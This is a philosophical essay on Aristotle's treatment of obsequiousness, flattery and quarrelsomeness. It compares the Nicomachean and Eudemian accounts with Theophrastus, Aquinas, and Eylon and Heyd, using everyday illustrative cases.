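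The Flatterer attaches himself to one important man. He tells his patron that more than thirty people were sitting in the Stoa, a public colonnade, discussing who was the foremost man in Athens, and that they all began and ended with the patron's name. He picks a bit of wool off his patron's coat. When the patron makes a feeble joke, he stuffs his cloak into his mouth as if he couldn't stop laughing. He buys apples and pears for the patron's children and gives them out while their father is watching. When they go to buy slippers, he says the patron's foot is more shapely than the shoe. He is the first guest to praise the wine, and at the theatre he takes the cushions from the slave and arranges them himself.

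The Complaisant Man tries to please everybody. He greets people from far off as "my dear fellow", holds them by both hands, walks a little way with them and asks when he will see them again. If he is helping one side in an arbitration, he tries to please the other side too. He tells foreigners they speak more justly than his fellow citizens. At dinner he asks the host to send for the children, says they are as like their father as figs, and plays games with them. Then he lets them fall asleep on top of him, although it hurts.

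De Temmerman warns that Aristotle and Theophrastus don't always apply the same character name to the same range of behavior, and "obsequious" and "flatterer" are good examples. Theophrastus defines flattery as companionship that is degrading but profitable to the flatterer, without specifying the kind of profit. His Flatterer eats at his patron's table but never asks for money. The definition is therefore closer to Aristotle's account in II.7 than to the one in IV.6.

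The Complaisant Man differs more from Aristotle's obsequious person. He pleases both sides in the arbitration to seem impartial, which means he cares about his reputation. On a literal reading of IV.6, this is an ulterior object, so he shouldn't count as an *areskos*. Theophrastus still calls him one, which is some evidence that Greeks applied the word to people who wanted others to think well of them. He also doesn't spare everyone's feelings, since his fellow citizens would hardly enjoy his remark about foreigners.

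Theophrastus also makes the two men easier to tell apart than Aristotle does, because they please different people. This suggests a better test of the shipowner's guests, which he could use while he was still rich: he could notice how they treat people who have nothing to give them. If a schoolteacher at the end of the table also reads out a bad poem, the obsequious neighbour will probably praise it as warmly as he praised the shipowner's, while the merchant may start talking to someone else. The shipowner would have to watch discreetly, because Theophrastus's Flatterer is very kind to children when their father is in the room.

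### Flatterers who don't know why they flatter

Eylon and Heyd describe two types of flatterer, which they connect with Aristotle's division in II.7. They compare the manipulative type to a snake and the obsequious type to a dog, and place them at opposite ends of a spectrum. The manipulator coolly plans his compliments to get something, such as a promotion. The obsequious flatterer looks up to someone and hopes that praise will replace the distance between them with a personal relationship. Eylon and Heyd think he is bound to fail, because he keeps behaving like an inferior while hoping for something closer to equality. They expect us to feel indignation at the manipulator and aversion or pity towards the obsequious flatterer, and they think both lack self-respect.

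They also think that the two types differ in how well they know themselves. The manipulator knows what he is doing and depends on deceiving the other person about it. The obsequious flatterer doesn't set out to deceive anyone, but his flattery involves self-deception because his own motives are "not fully transparent to him".

The obsequious flatterer in Eylon and Heyd's article differs somewhat from Aristotle's obsequious person. They say that bosses and teachers can't normally flatter their subordinates or students, because flattery comes from someone in a weaker position. Aristotle's obsequious person tries not to hurt anyone he meets, so a headmaster who praises every essay his pupils write could be one. Eylon and Heyd's flatterer also wants a relationship with one particular person, which is a definite aim even if he doesn't recognise it. He is closer to the person who pleases others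 in order to be liked.

Eylon and Heyd's claim about hidden motives is still plausible for many obsequious people. "I don't like hurting anyone" is a respectable and usually true reason, so someone who gives it has little cause to look for another. The shipowner's neighbour might say it sincerely and realise how much she wanted him to like her only when he thanked somebody else for the encouragement. But Eylon and Heyd offer little argument for the claim beyond the flatterer's psychological need, and some people know that they agree to things because they want to be liked, complain about it to their friends, and still do it. Self-deception is probably common among obsequious people without being part of what makes them obsequious.

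If motives can be hidden, asking someone won't always reveal which character he has. Eylon and Heyd point out that an obsequious person may mistake himself for a scheming flatterer. People despise grovelling more than scheming, so a man who grovels may prefer to believe that he is being clever. The wine merchant could tell his wife that he flatters the shipowner only for the orders, when in fact he longs for the great man's attention. If he found himself visiting the two rooms over the shop every week with nothing to sell, he would have reason to doubt his own account. The test of lost money is unreliable, but it can sometimes correct what a person believes about himself.

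They add that manipulative flatterers become obsequious in practice when flattery becomes a habit. This agrees with Aristotle's view that people acquire states of character by repeated action. A salesman may begin by praising his customers' taste to sell them carpets, and after thirty years find that he can't contradict anyone, even when he has nothing to gain.

### Why most people enjoy flattery

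In VIII.8, Aristotle says that most people love flattery because they love honour. They would rather be loved than love, and being loved seems to them close to being honoured. He describes the flatterer as "a friend in an inferior position" (Cleveland State translation, *Book 8*), or someone who pretends to be one and to love more than he is loved.

Aristotle's inferior friend is the weaker party in an unequal friendship. A note to another translation explains that he gets more than he gives and makes up the difference with extra affection or esteem. Both can be sincere. Aristotle thinks loving is the best way for unequal people to become friends, because it gives them a kind of equality. The shipowner may have a former clerk who owes him his career and sincerely admires him. At dinner, the clerk would behave much like the wine merchant. Flattery is hard to detect partly because the flatterer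 imitates a real and fairly common kind of friend.

Aristotle's account also helps explain why people enjoy compliments they don't believe. Eylon and Heyd quote George Bernard Shaw's remark that "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." The shipowner may suspect that the merchant has no interest in poetry and still be pleased, because nobody bothers to flatter a man without money or influence. Eylon and Heyd also mention Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, where Decius says that Caesar is flattered to be told he hates flatterers, and agrees that he does.

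Eylon and Heyd think that trusting people are especially vulnerable to flattery, along with vain people and those desperate for love. Someone who never enjoyed a compliment would be safe from it, but he would also miss honest praise, which is worth having when it comes from people who know what they are talking about. They therefore see this vulnerability as a danger that comes with a good quality, since nobody can be open to friendship and also certain of everyone's motives.

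Obsequious people who want to be liked resemble people who enjoy flattery, because both care more about being loved than about loving. Aristotle thinks friendship consists more in loving. His example is mothers who give their children to others to bring up. They still love the children and are content to see them do well, even though the children don't know them and give them nothing in return. A parent who badly needed to be liked would find it hard even to tell a tired child that it was time to leave the party.

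## What is wrong with the quarrelsome person, and which vice is worst?

Aristotle describes quarrelsome people in one clause of IV.6: they oppose everything and care "not a whit" about giving pain. A person can have either fault without the other. On a village hall committee, a nervous treasurer may query every item in the budget and apologise each time, while a tactless member tells the secretary that her minutes are dull and then votes for everything she proposes. A quarrelsome member has both faults. He votes against mending the roof because the builder charges too much, and when the secretary finds a cheaper builder, he votes against that too, saying that cheap work never lasts. He doesn't think to thank her for the three weekends she spent collecting quotations.

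The quarrelsome person is at fault for objecting regardless of what is proposed, not for objecting at all. Aristotle uses the verb *duscherainein*, to object, for the friendly person too. When he returns to the quarrelsome person at the end of the chapter, he only adds *pasi*, which means "to everything" or perhaps "to everyone". Nobody literally objects to everything, and the number of objections someone makes is a poor guide to character. An honest accountant in a dishonest firm may object to most of the payments he sees, but he would approve an honest one. The quarrelsome person, like the obsequious person, knows what he will say before he has heard the proposal.

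Aristotle divides people who please too much by their motives. He could have divided quarrelsome people the same way, but he doesn't. A diner who complains about every meal to get money off the bill is a fairly exact counterpart of the flatterer, and other people contradict to look clever or because they are bored. Perhaps Aristotle left out the division because he thought few people make a living by being disagreeable.

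In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas quotes the clause in a Latin version that adds a motive: quarrelsome people oppose everything *causa eius quod est contristare*, "for the sake of giving pain". The translator probably read the Greek words for "giving pain" as a phrase of purpose, when they depend on the verb "care". In the same article, Aquinas first describes a man who isn't afraid to be disagreeable and later mentions an intention to displease. These are different characters, because a malicious man has to study what will hurt you and would agree with you if agreement hurt more, while Aristotle's quarrelsome person doesn't take that much interest in you.

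### Anger and frankness

Aristotle deals with anger separately, in IV.5. Anger is a feeling that something provokes, and it comes to an end. Hot-tempered people flare up, retaliate and calm down, while sulky people stay angry until revenge replaces their pain with pleasure. The quarrelsome man on the committee may not be angry at all. Nobody has injured him, so an apology can't appease him, and he may leave in a good mood. Of the people in IV.5, the choleric resemble him most, because they are ready to be angry with everything on every occasion. They might be hard to tell from him at a meeting, but they would be upset and he would not.

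Aquinas agrees that quarrelling sometimes comes from anger, but points out that it can have many other causes, and he classifies vices by the kind of act, not by its cause. He also separates quarrelling, in which a man simply doesn't mind being disagreeable to the person speaking, from discord, in which he contradicts someone because he lacks love for him. If the committee member opposed only the secretary's proposals, because she had once beaten him in an election, his fault would be discord.

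Quarrelsome people often call themselves frank. *Aristotle, civility, frankness*, which takes up a dispute about manners among academic philosophers, rejects the idea that frankness and civility are opposites. On its account, stating your own position doesn't excuse rudeness, and an appeal to civility can't by itself stop you from stating it. There are no set rules about wording, because what matters is why a person says something, when, and to whom. "The hall can't afford this roof" could come from a frank member or a quarrelsome one. The frank member says it because there are four hundred pounds in the account, and he will withdraw the objection if somebody finds a grant, while the quarrelsome member will object to the grant too.

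A quarrelsome person is sometimes useful, because someone who opposes every plan will oppose the bad ones, which an obsequious committee might have let through. But his colleagues can't learn much from his opposition, since he would have opposed a good plan too, and after a year or two they will probably stop listening. The hall would do better to ask a different member each month to argue against whatever the others want. Taking that role would not be evidence of a quarrelsome character, since the member would be opposing everything for only one evening, with everyone's consent and for the good of the hall.

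### Why the two extremes seem to be opposites

Aristotle ends IV.6 by saying that the extremes seem opposed to each other because the mean has no name. This is puzzling at first, because in II.8 he says that extremes really are opposed to each other, and more strongly than either is to the mean. He argues there that contraries are things as far apart as possible, and that too much is further from too little than either is from the right amount. If obsequiousness and quarrelsomeness really are contraries, the missing name isn't needed to explain why they seem opposed.

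It does explain why people overlook the third possibility. In Ross's translation the extremes seem "contradictory", which is stronger than the Greek but describes the mistake well. Odd and even are contradictory because every whole number must be one or the other. Black and white are only contraries, since a wall can be neither. Without a word for friendliness, people tend to treat pleasing and opposing like odd and even. In IV.5 Aristotle borrows the name "good temper" for the mean, so he can say that people contrast it with excessive anger. In IV.6 the mean has no name, which leaves only the two extremes to contrast with each other.

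Suppose a junior doctor realises that she has been agreeing with her consultant about everything, including a diagnosis she doubted. Ashamed, she resolves to be honest. If she mistakenly believes that opposition is the only alternative to flattery, she may start challenging him in front of patients about matters on which he is right, and take his annoyance as proof that she is no longer a flatterer. She has stopped trying to please him, but she still isn't judging each diagnosis on its merits. Plutarch warns that we should escape a vice through virtue and not through the opposite vice, and he thinks that hurting people to no purpose is the most shameful way to prove that one is no flatterer.

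The same confusion can affect people who have been too harsh. A manager whose staff complain about his criticism may decide to praise all their work, although they would have been content with criticism of only the bad work, given in private.

### Which extreme should a person avoid?

Aristotle gives general advice about extremes in II.8 and II.9 (Peters's translation, Standard Ebooks). He thinks one extreme is often more opposed to the mean than the other, either because it resembles the mean less or because we are more inclined to it. Rashness looks more like courage than cowardice does, so we contrast courage with cowardice. We are naturally drawn to pleasure and slide easily into self-indulgence, so we contrast temperance with self-indulgence and hardly ever with insensibility to pleasure.

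These grounds give different answers when applied to friendliness. If we judge by resemblance, quarrelsomeness is further from the mean, because obsequious and friendly people both like to give pleasure and are wary of hurting others. If we judge by inclination, pleasing too much seems to be the extreme to watch, because agreeing with people is usually pleasanter than contradicting them, and most of us have given undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism.

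In nearby chapters Aristotle says which extreme is worse. He considers meanness worse than extravagance, and boasting worse than mock modesty. Excessive anger is worse than deficient anger on both grounds, because it is more common and bad-tempered people are "worse to live with". He makes no such comparison in IV.6, possibly because he saw that the grounds conflict there, though he may simply not have considered the matter.

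His practical advice in II.9 is more helpful, because it depends on the individual. Since the mean is hard to hit, we should first keep away from the more dangerous extreme. Then we should each work out from our pleasures and pains which way we tend to go wrong, and pull ourselves in the opposite direction, as people straighten a bent stick by bending it the other way. The junior doctor enjoys her consultant's approval and feels sick at the thought of correcting him, so she should lean towards speaking up, even when she is unsure whether a doubt is worth mentioning.

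Leaning toward the opposite vice is different from adopting it. Aristotle wants the stick to end up straight, and if someone keeps bending it, it will be crooked the other way. The doctor should raise doubts she really has, including some she would once have thought too small, but she shouldn't invent any. She can stop leaning when she no longer dreads disagreeing, which may happen after some months. Aristotle doesn't say how far to lean or for how long.

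Aristotle also tells us to be on guard against pleasure in every case, because we are poor judges of it. He says we should feel about it as the old men of Troy felt about Helen, whom they admired but wanted to send away. This warning applies to quarrelsomeness as well as obsequiousness, because some people enjoy a row. If the man on the committee feels a small thrill when the secretary starts to read out a proposal, he has as much reason to distrust his objections as the doctor has to distrust her agreement, and he should lean towards voting yes.

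None of this settles which vice is morally worst. An extreme may be more dangerous to us only because we are more likely to fall into it, even if it is no worse than the other. The obsequious person and the flatterer both err by excess, and the advice doesn't distinguish between them, so we can't use it to decide which is worse.

### Aquinas on slight and grave flattery

Aquinas does rank these vices, as sins. He calls a sin mortal if it is contrary to charity, the love of God and of one's neighbour, and venial, or slight, if it isn't. He says flattery can be mortal in three ways (New Advent translation). A man may praise another's sin, and so encourage him in it. He may flatter someone to deceive him and injure him in body or soul. Or his praise may become an occasion for the other person to sin, even though he didn't intend this. In that case, Aquinas says, we must consider how serious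 the fall was, and whether the flatterer gave the occasion or the other person merely took it.

Aquinas counts flattery as only a venial sin when it comes from one of the milder motives he lists, such as a mere craving to please. But a kind motive should not make the sin slight when the flatterer praises a wrong. Suppose a man boasts that he has tricked his sister out of her share of their father's house, and an obsequious friend, thinking he wants to hear it, tells him he was quite right. The friend gains nothing and means no harm, but his praise makes the man less likely to give the money back. Aquinas does not discuss this combination, but when he writes about praising sin, he makes no exception for people who do it to be pleasant.

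His categories also leave out a common kind of flatterer, who isn't in need but praises his manager's golf to get a better office. This flattery injures nobody in body or soul, so by the test of charity it is probably a slight sin. It would be more serious if somebody else had a right to the office.

Aquinas does not blame the flatterer alone for the results. One of the authorities he discusses holds that a flatterer's tongue does more harm than a persecutor's sword. Aquinas accepts that praise of sin damages more important goods, since it harms the soul. But he argues that a sword can kill a man by itself, whereas flattery alone can never make him sin. Even after being flattered, the man who tricked his sister can still think about what he did.

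### Why quarrelling is graver but flattery is viler

In New Advent's *Question 116. Quarreling*, Aquinas argues that quarrelling is a worse sin than flattery, if we compare the two as kinds. A vice is graver the more it conflicts with the virtue opposed to it. Friendliness tends more towards pleasing people than displeasing them, so someone who displeases too much has departed further from it than someone who pleases too much. This is very close to Aristotle's argument from resemblance in II.8, but Aquinas uses it to measure guilt.

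Motives can change the ranking in a particular case. Flattery is sometimes worse, as when someone uses deceit to get honour or profit he doesn't deserve, but so is quarrelling, as when someone wants to deny the truth or make others despise the speaker. A person who contradicts a witness to hide a crime does worse than one who compliments a neighbour's roses to borrow a ladder, but this doesn't show that quarrelling is always worse.

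Aquinas also considers the objection that flattery does more harm. He replies that a flatterer may harm people by secretly deceiving them and a quarreller by openly attacking them. Other things being equal, he thinks open harm is worse, just as robbery is a worse sin than theft. The comparison works if the loss is the same, because a robber adds violence and insult. A colleague who ruins your reputation in front of the whole office also humiliates you. But other things are often unequal. You can answer a man who attacks your business plan, and his attack may even lead you to improve it. If he flatters you into borrowing money for it, you don't know there is anything to answer. Secrecy often makes a harm larger, and Aquinas's reply allows for this, but he doesn't say how often it happens.

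Aquinas concedes that flattery is viler than quarrelling, but he distinguishes how ugly a sin is from how serious it is. He thinks that what is fine in a human being comes from reason, and that deceit shows a certain weakness and falseness of reason, while sins committed in the open sometimes come from greater contempt. A man may proudly tell his friends that he shouted at a waiter, but he is unlikely to mention flattering his landlord. People are more ashamed of flattering than of quarrelling because they feel shame at what is ugly, so their shame doesn't prove that flattery is the graver sin.

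The strength of the charge of contempt depends partly on the version of Aristotle's sentence. If quarrelsome people aim at giving pain, they clearly hold others in contempt. If they are only indifferent to giving it, as in the Greek, the charge is weaker but still has some force. The man on the committee treats the secretary's feelings as irrelevant to how he should speak to her, and most people would call that contempt even if he has never thought about her enough to despise her.

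### Does quarrelling leave friendship intact?

Eylon and Heyd allow that Aquinas may be right about the general tendency of the virtue, but they doubt that the comparison is valid. In their view, flattery undermines the possibility of true friendship because it replaces it with a false image and leaves someone deluded. Quarrelling deceives nobody and takes place between people on an equal footing, and friends naturally quarrel now and then.

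This is a good defence of the occasional quarrel, but Aristotle and Aquinas are discussing a settled habit of opposing people. Two sisters who argue about politics every Christmas may be very close. If one of them contradicted everything her sister said all year round, her sister would probably stop phoning. Quarrelsome people also don't always pick quarrels with their equals. A senior surgeon may contradict every nurse on the ward, and none of them can safely answer back.

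Aristotle also gives evidence against the reply in VIII.6, where he says that friendship arises less readily among sour and elderly people because they are, in Ross's translation, "less good-tempered" and enjoy company less. The Greek for "less good-tempered" is *duskoloteroi*, the comparative of *duskolos*, one of the two words for the quarrelsome person in IV.6. Such people can wish each other well and help each other in need, but they are hardly friends, because they don't spend their days together or delight in each other. So a quarrelsome character also keeps people from friendship, though it doesn't rule out goodwill.

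Eylon and Heyd are still right about delusion. A person whose only companion is quarrelsome knows that he lacks a friend and can look for one elsewhere. A person whose companion is a skilful flatterer thinks he already has a friend, and he may confide in the flatterer, take his advice and neglect people who would have been better company. Flattery is therefore harder to overcome as an obstacle to friendship, because the person being flattered sees no reason to try.

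### Is the flatterer worse than the obsequious person?

Suppose a widow is considering selling her house to a developer and asks two people for their opinion. The developer's agent, who will get a commission, calls the decision brave and sensible. Her neighbour thinks the price is far too low but also calls the decision sensible, because the widow looks so relieved to have made it. If she sells, she loses the same amount of money whichever of them persuaded her.

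Most people would still blame the agent more, because he uses her trust to bring about her mistake and profits from it, while the neighbour only fails to prevent it. Aristotle makes a similar judgment about boasting in IV.7, where he considers a man who boasts with no further aim futile rather than bad, and judges one who boasts for money more harshly. Eylon and Heyd add that a manipulative flatterer may wrong third parties, such as the colleague who should have had the promotion. A merely obsequious person is less likely to do this, because he isn't competing for anything.

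The obsequious person is in another respect worse to rely on than the flatterer. The agent praises the widow's decision only when it serves his interest. If she decided to keep her house, he would argue with her, and if she paid him a commission that rose with the price, he would have a good reason to tell her that the offer was too low. A flatterer's interest sometimes coincides with the other person's, and he will then give pain as readily as a friend would. The neighbour will agree with the widow whether she sells or stays. No change in the offer gives him a reason to object, since he only ever wanted her to be pleased.

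The neighbour's fault may also be harder to correct. The agent knows what he is doing and might stop if the law required him to disclose his commission. The neighbour thinks his silence is kind, and the widow's thanks will confirm this belief. He also tries to please everyone he meets, whereas the agent tries to please only people with houses to sell. Over a lifetime, an obsequious man could easily do more damage than a flatterer with modest ambitions.

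That is a reason to be careful about asking the neighbour for advice, but it does not make him the worse man. Blame depends on what someone is willing to do to another person, and the agent is willing to let the widow lose her money so that he can have some of it. The neighbour would be horrified if he understood what his agreement had cost her. The quarrelsome man on the committee is harder to rank, because he would have told her at once that the price was absurd, but he would have said the same about a fair price.

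## Is obsequiousness a failure of friendliness or of self-respect?

In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the obsequious person's fault is that he gives too much pleasure. Aristotle says what such people praise and what they think they owe to others, but not what they think of themselves, so a person of high rank could be as obsequious as a servant. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, however, the obsequious person treats everyone as his superior and lacks dignity.

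### Two scales instead of one

*Eudemian Ethics Book 3* (1981, translated by H. Rackham) places friendliness between animosity and flattery. The flatterer readily goes along with his companions' desires in everything, the hostile person opposes all of them, and the friendly person goes along with what seems best. Aristotle doesn't mention money or any other gain here. The merchant and the neighbour who praised the shipowner's bad poem would therefore both be flatterers if they behaved like that about everything, even though only the merchant wanted an order. The Eudemian flatterer behaves almost exactly like the obsequious person in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

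Aristotle then places obsequiousness on a separate scale, where the mean is dignity (*semnotes*). The word comes from *semnos*, which Greeks used of gods and solemn occasions, but also of pompous people. One extreme is self-will (*authadeia*), the fault of a contemptuous man who has no regard for anyone else. The other is obsequiousness, the fault of a man who has regard for other people in everything and is "inferior to everybody". A dignified person has regard for other people in some things but not all, and for those who deserve it. Aristotle praises both friendliness and dignity, though he denies in this treatise that they are virtues.

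A few lines earlier he describes modesty in much the same way. The shameless man cares about nobody's opinion, the bashful man about everybody's, and the modest man about the opinion of people who seem good. But modesty differs from dignity because it concerns what others think of us, not how far we arrange our lives around them. A man who blushes whenever anyone looks at his shoes is bashful, and if he also changes them whenever anyone tells him to, he is becoming obsequious.

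The *Magna Moralia* has the same two scales but describes the characters differently. Its self-willed man avoids meeting or talking to anybody, and the treatise explains his Greek name, *authades*, as "self-pleasing". Its obsequious man will keep company with anyone, anywhere and in any circumstances. Of Aristotle's accounts, this one best fits Theophrastus's Complaisant Man, who greets people from far off and asks when he will see them again. The dignified man tries to please only those who deserve it.

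The *Magna Moralia* describes the extremes of friendliness partly in terms of truth. The flatterer adds more than is proper and true, while the unfriendly man makes things out to be less than they are and will oppose people even against his own opinion. Eylon and Heyd suggest that if the virtue concerned how people convey truth, the opposite of flattery would be bluntness or tactlessness. But the unfriendly man of the *Magna Moralia* is not blunt, because he says unwelcome things even when they are false, such as complaining that hot soup is cold.

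| Treatise | Deficiency | Mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.6 | quarrelsome: opposes everything | friendliness, which has no name | obsequious: pleases with no further aim; flatterer: pleases for gain |
| *Eudemian Ethics* III.7, friendliness | animosity: runs counter to every desire | friendliness: goes along with what seems best | flattery: falls in with every desire |
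| *Eudemian Ethics* III.7, dignity | self-will: has no regard for anyone | dignity: has regard for those who deserve it | obsequiousness: is inferior to everybody |
| *Magna Moralia* I.31 | unfriendliness: says less than the truth | friendliness: neither adds nor takes away | flattery: says more than is proper and true |
| *Magna Moralia* I.28 | self-will: avoids everyone's company | dignity: pleases those who are worthy | obsequiousness: keeps company with everyone |

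### What "inferior to everybody" means

The two Eudemian scales overlap. On the friendliness scale, people go wrong in how far they go along with what others enjoy, and on the dignity scale, they go wrong in how they rank themselves against others. But in Book II of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle also defines the two faults on the dignity scale in terms of pleasure. Obsequiousness is doing everything to give pleasure, and self-will is giving it seldom and reluctantly. The flatterer, in the same list, is someone too ready to join in praise. The obsequious person is therefore still a pleaser, as the Greek word implies, and Book III adds that he takes the lowest place.

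The Greek for "inferior" is *elatton*, "less", which could mean either that the obsequious man believes he is worth less than others or that he only behaves as if he were. The difference matters because people often behave like inferiors for good reasons. In his discussion of greatness of spirit, Aristotle says that nobody would call a resident alien small-spirited for submitting to authority and not claiming office, though they would say it of a well-born citizen who thought office important. By the same reasoning, an apprentice electrician who does what he is told all day is not obsequious, because he knows less than the electrician and has agreed to take instructions. He would start to be obsequious if he also let the electrician decide how he spent his Saturdays.

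Small-spiritedness is close to obsequiousness, but the small-spirited man may stay at home, while the obsequious man of the *Magna Moralia* is always in company. The small-spirited man thinks he deserves less than he does, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle says that people find such men too retiring.

The person who pleases too much looks closer to the mean on the friendliness scale, but the self-willed man looks closer on the dignity scale. Earlier in Book III, Aristotle says that opposite characters sometimes claim the same quality. The daring man claims to be brave, for example, and the self-willed man claims to be *semnos*. Rackham translates *semnos* as "proud" there and "dignified" in the later passage, so an English reader may not notice that the word is the same. A man who never answers his neighbours' invitations can more easily think of himself as dignified than a man who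 runs errands for the whole street.

One person can also have both faults. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that the extremes are more opposed to each other than to the mean. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says the reverse, because the extremes often occur together in the same people, such as "venturesome cowards", and the mean never occurs with either. An office manager who agrees with every director but doesn't know the name of the woman who has cleaned his room for six years is obsequious towards the directors and self-willed towards her. He doesn't quite meet the definition of obsequiousness, because he isn't inferior to everybody, but he is a more familiar figure than someone who defers to everyone. He mistakenly judges people by their power, whereas the dignified person asks whether they deserve his regard. Aristotle similarly says that the great-spirited man cares more about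 what one good man thinks than about what many ordinary people think.

### Failing on one scale only

If the scales are separate, a person should be able to go wrong on one and not on the other. Suppose a bookkeeper works for a family firm. He tells the owners that they can't afford a second van, and he doesn't give way when they are annoyed, because he has done the sums. He praises their work when it is good. But he takes his holidays in November because everyone else wants August, fetches the sandwiches, and has given his desk by the window to a trainee who didn't ask for it. He apologises when people bump into him. He pleases and displeases people much as a friendly person would, but he lives as though his own convenience didn't matter.

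He may be able to go on like this, because he may find it easy to be firm on the company's behalf and impossible on his own. Plenty of people will argue with a shop about a friend's faulty kettle but keep quiet about their own. In most people, though, the habit of giving way would spread, and a man who can't keep his own desk will probably find it hard to hold out about a van.

The opposite case is a celebrated, retired architect whose neighbours show her their plans for extensions. She praises all of them, including one with a staircase that will stop the front door from opening, because she hates to disappoint people. She doesn't think she is anyone's inferior, and she turns down invitations that bore her. By the standards of the *Nicomachean Ethics* she is obsequious, since a small disappointment now would save her neighbour a great deal of trouble and money. On the Eudemian friendliness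 scale she is a flatterer, at least about building plans, but she has no fault on the dignity scale.

So a person can please too much or defer too much without doing both. Aristotle uses the word *areskos* for both faults, in different treatises, which is one reason it is hard to say in general what obsequious people are like.

### Why Aristotle thinks flatterers are servile

The *Nicomachean Ethics* has no separate virtue of dignity, but IV.3 covers part of the subject in describing the great-souled man, who claims great honours and deserves them. Aristotle says that such a man can't live at another person's direction, unless that person is a friend, because that would be slavish. For this reason, he adds, all flatterers are servile and humble people are flatterers. Ross translates "humble" as "people lacking in self-respect", which is how self-respect comes into many English discussions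 of the passage. The Greek word, *tapeinoi*, means "low", and can refer to a person's position as well as his character.

The Greek phrase for living at another's direction is *pros allon zen*, literally "to live with reference to another". Aristotle uses nearly the same words in the *Eudemian Ethics* for what the self-willed man never does and the obsequious man always does. But in *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.3 he applies them to flatterers, and the word Ross translates as "servile" is *thetikoi*, from *thes*, a free man who worked for wages. That word suits the flatterer of IV.6, who pleases people for money, better than the obsequious person, whom nobody pays.

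When Aristotle says that all flatterers are servile, he probably means only that they behave servilely. The developer's agent who praised the widow's decision to sell her house may despise her, and he certainly doesn't think he is beneath her. But while he wants her signature, he has to laugh at her jokes and admire her curtains, so what she likes determines what he says. Aristotle's other claim, that humble people are flatterers, is an exaggeration. Many people with a low opinion of themselves hardly speak, and Aristotle's own small-souled man holds back.

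The exception for friends shows that Aristotle doesn't object to living by someone else's wishes as such. A man who moves to another town because his oldest friend is ill there lets that friend's needs direct his life, and no one would call him servile. Aristotle doesn't explain the exception in IV.3, but in his account of friendship, good friends want good things for each other for the other's sake. The sick friend would not ask for the move lightly, and would do the same in return. The agent and the widow can't expect anything like this from each other.

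The great-souled man also treats rank in the opposite way to the office manager. Aristotle says that he is lofty with people of high rank and moderate with those of middling rank, because being superior to the great is difficult and impressive, while lording it over humble people is vulgar. The verb for being lofty, *semnunesthai*, shares a root with the Eudemian word for dignity. So some of what Aristotle says about dignity in the *Eudemian Ethics* appears under greatness of soul in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. But greatness of soul belongs only to people who deserve great honours, and the bookkeeper, who deserves only ordinary ones, would still benefit from some dignity.

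### Does obsequious flattery defeat itself?

Eylon and Heyd give the fullest argument that obsequiousness is a failure of self-respect. Their obsequious flatterer, such as a student who praises his professor, wants to make a relationship between people of different rank more personal, but each compliment confirms the distance he hoped to reduce. The professor enjoys the honour and ignores the wish for friendship behind it. On their account, respect recognises a proper distance between people, whereas friends can do without the signs of distance. The flatterer offers more of those signs in the hope of becoming closer.

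They contrast the flatterer with a suitor. Courtship often fails, but usually because the other person isn't interested, and we can feel sorry for the suitor without thinking him weak. The flatterer's failure, they argue, is inherent in flattery. They find an early picture of him in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where an ageing lover follows a boy around like a servant and disgusts him with excessive, misplaced praise. They think a flatterer eventually earns the contempt of the person he flatters, everyone who watches, and possibly himself.

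The obsequious person loses self-respect by failing to live up to his own standards. The student wants the professor's friendship because he knows that friendship and honest praise are worth having, yet he offers and accepts imitations of both. This is different from having a low opinion of oneself. Eylon and Heyd mention the philosopher Avishai Margalit's account, in which a groveller sacrifices his self-respect by humiliating himself for some advantage, which may be self-esteem. A student who has humbled himself all term for one kind word may feel better about himself when it comes. Eylon and Heyd also allow that submission is sometimes necessary or a means of survival, and they criticize people who choose it freely.

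The argument shows that flattery can't amount to friendship, but a flatterer may still make a friend. The professor may enjoy the student's admiration, invite him to lunch, and find him good company once he calms down. Aristotle thinks affection can make friends of unequal people, and some flatterers are fond of the person they flatter. But the student will become the professor's friend only if he stops flattering or the professor learns to see past it.

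The argument also depends on the flatterer wanting to be closer to someone. Eylon and Heyd distinguish flattery from servility, which they regard as a general disposition, because the flatterer wants to break down the hierarchy to some extent while the servile person acknowledges it. The obsequious man of the *Eudemian Ethics* sounds more like their servile person. If the bookkeeper fetches sandwiches because he thinks that is his place, he isn't trying to become anybody's friend, and his behaviour doesn't defeat any aim of his. The charge that he lacks self-respect still seems fair, but it needs a different defence, and the best is probably that he misjudges his own worth, since he would think it unfair if the owners treated the trainee as he treats himself.

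The architect is a harder test. Eylon and Heyd might reply that she isn't a flatterer, since her neighbours look up to her. That would save their argument, but it would leave out someone Aristotle would count as obsequious. If we apply their idea of self-respect to her anyway, the result depends on her standards. If she would once have dismissed an assistant for passing those drawings, she is betraying a standard she still holds, and she may feel slightly ashamed. But if she sincerely believes that a happy afternoon matters more than a staircase, she is living up to bad standards.

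Her kindness has a different defect. She assumes that her neighbours can't bear to hear about a mistake with a door. She would want another architect to tell her about such a mistake, so she is treating her neighbours as less able to take criticism than she is, and if she shows anyone too little respect, it is them rather than herself.

Suppose instead that she praises the plans out of confidence. She finds other people's extensions trivial, doesn't need their good opinion, and says "How lovely" because it is the quickest way to get back to her book. She pleases everyone, as the Eudemian flatterer does, but because she has no regard for them, which is the mark of the self-willed man. She goes too far on the friendliness scale but falls short on the dignity scale, so telling her to respect herself more would make her worse.

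### Can the accounts be combined?

Scholars have explained the difference between the treatises according to which they think came first. Some older scholars believed that Aristotle's pupil Eudemus wrote the *Eudemian Ethics* and split the single quality of the *Nicomachean Ethics* into two. Most scholars now think that Aristotle wrote the *Eudemian Ethics* himself, and wrote it earlier. If so, he began with two scales and later merged them. He kept the obsequious person as one kind of excess on the friendliness scale, distinguished him from the flatterer, who pleases people for gain, and dropped dignity as a separate mean. This is plausible, because the obsequious person and the flatterer both please too much and so seem to belong on the same scale, but Aristotle never says that he changed his mind.

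Eylon and Heyd cite only the *Nicomachean Ethics*, think that Aristotle fits flattery into his model of virtue "somewhat artificially", and take more from Plato. Their obsequious flatterer both praises too much and puts himself too low, two faults that Aristotle placed on different scales in the *Eudemian Ethics*. This character is real and probably common, but the examples of the bookkeeper and the architect suggest that it is one of several, and that lack of self-respect often causes people to please too much but is not essential to it.

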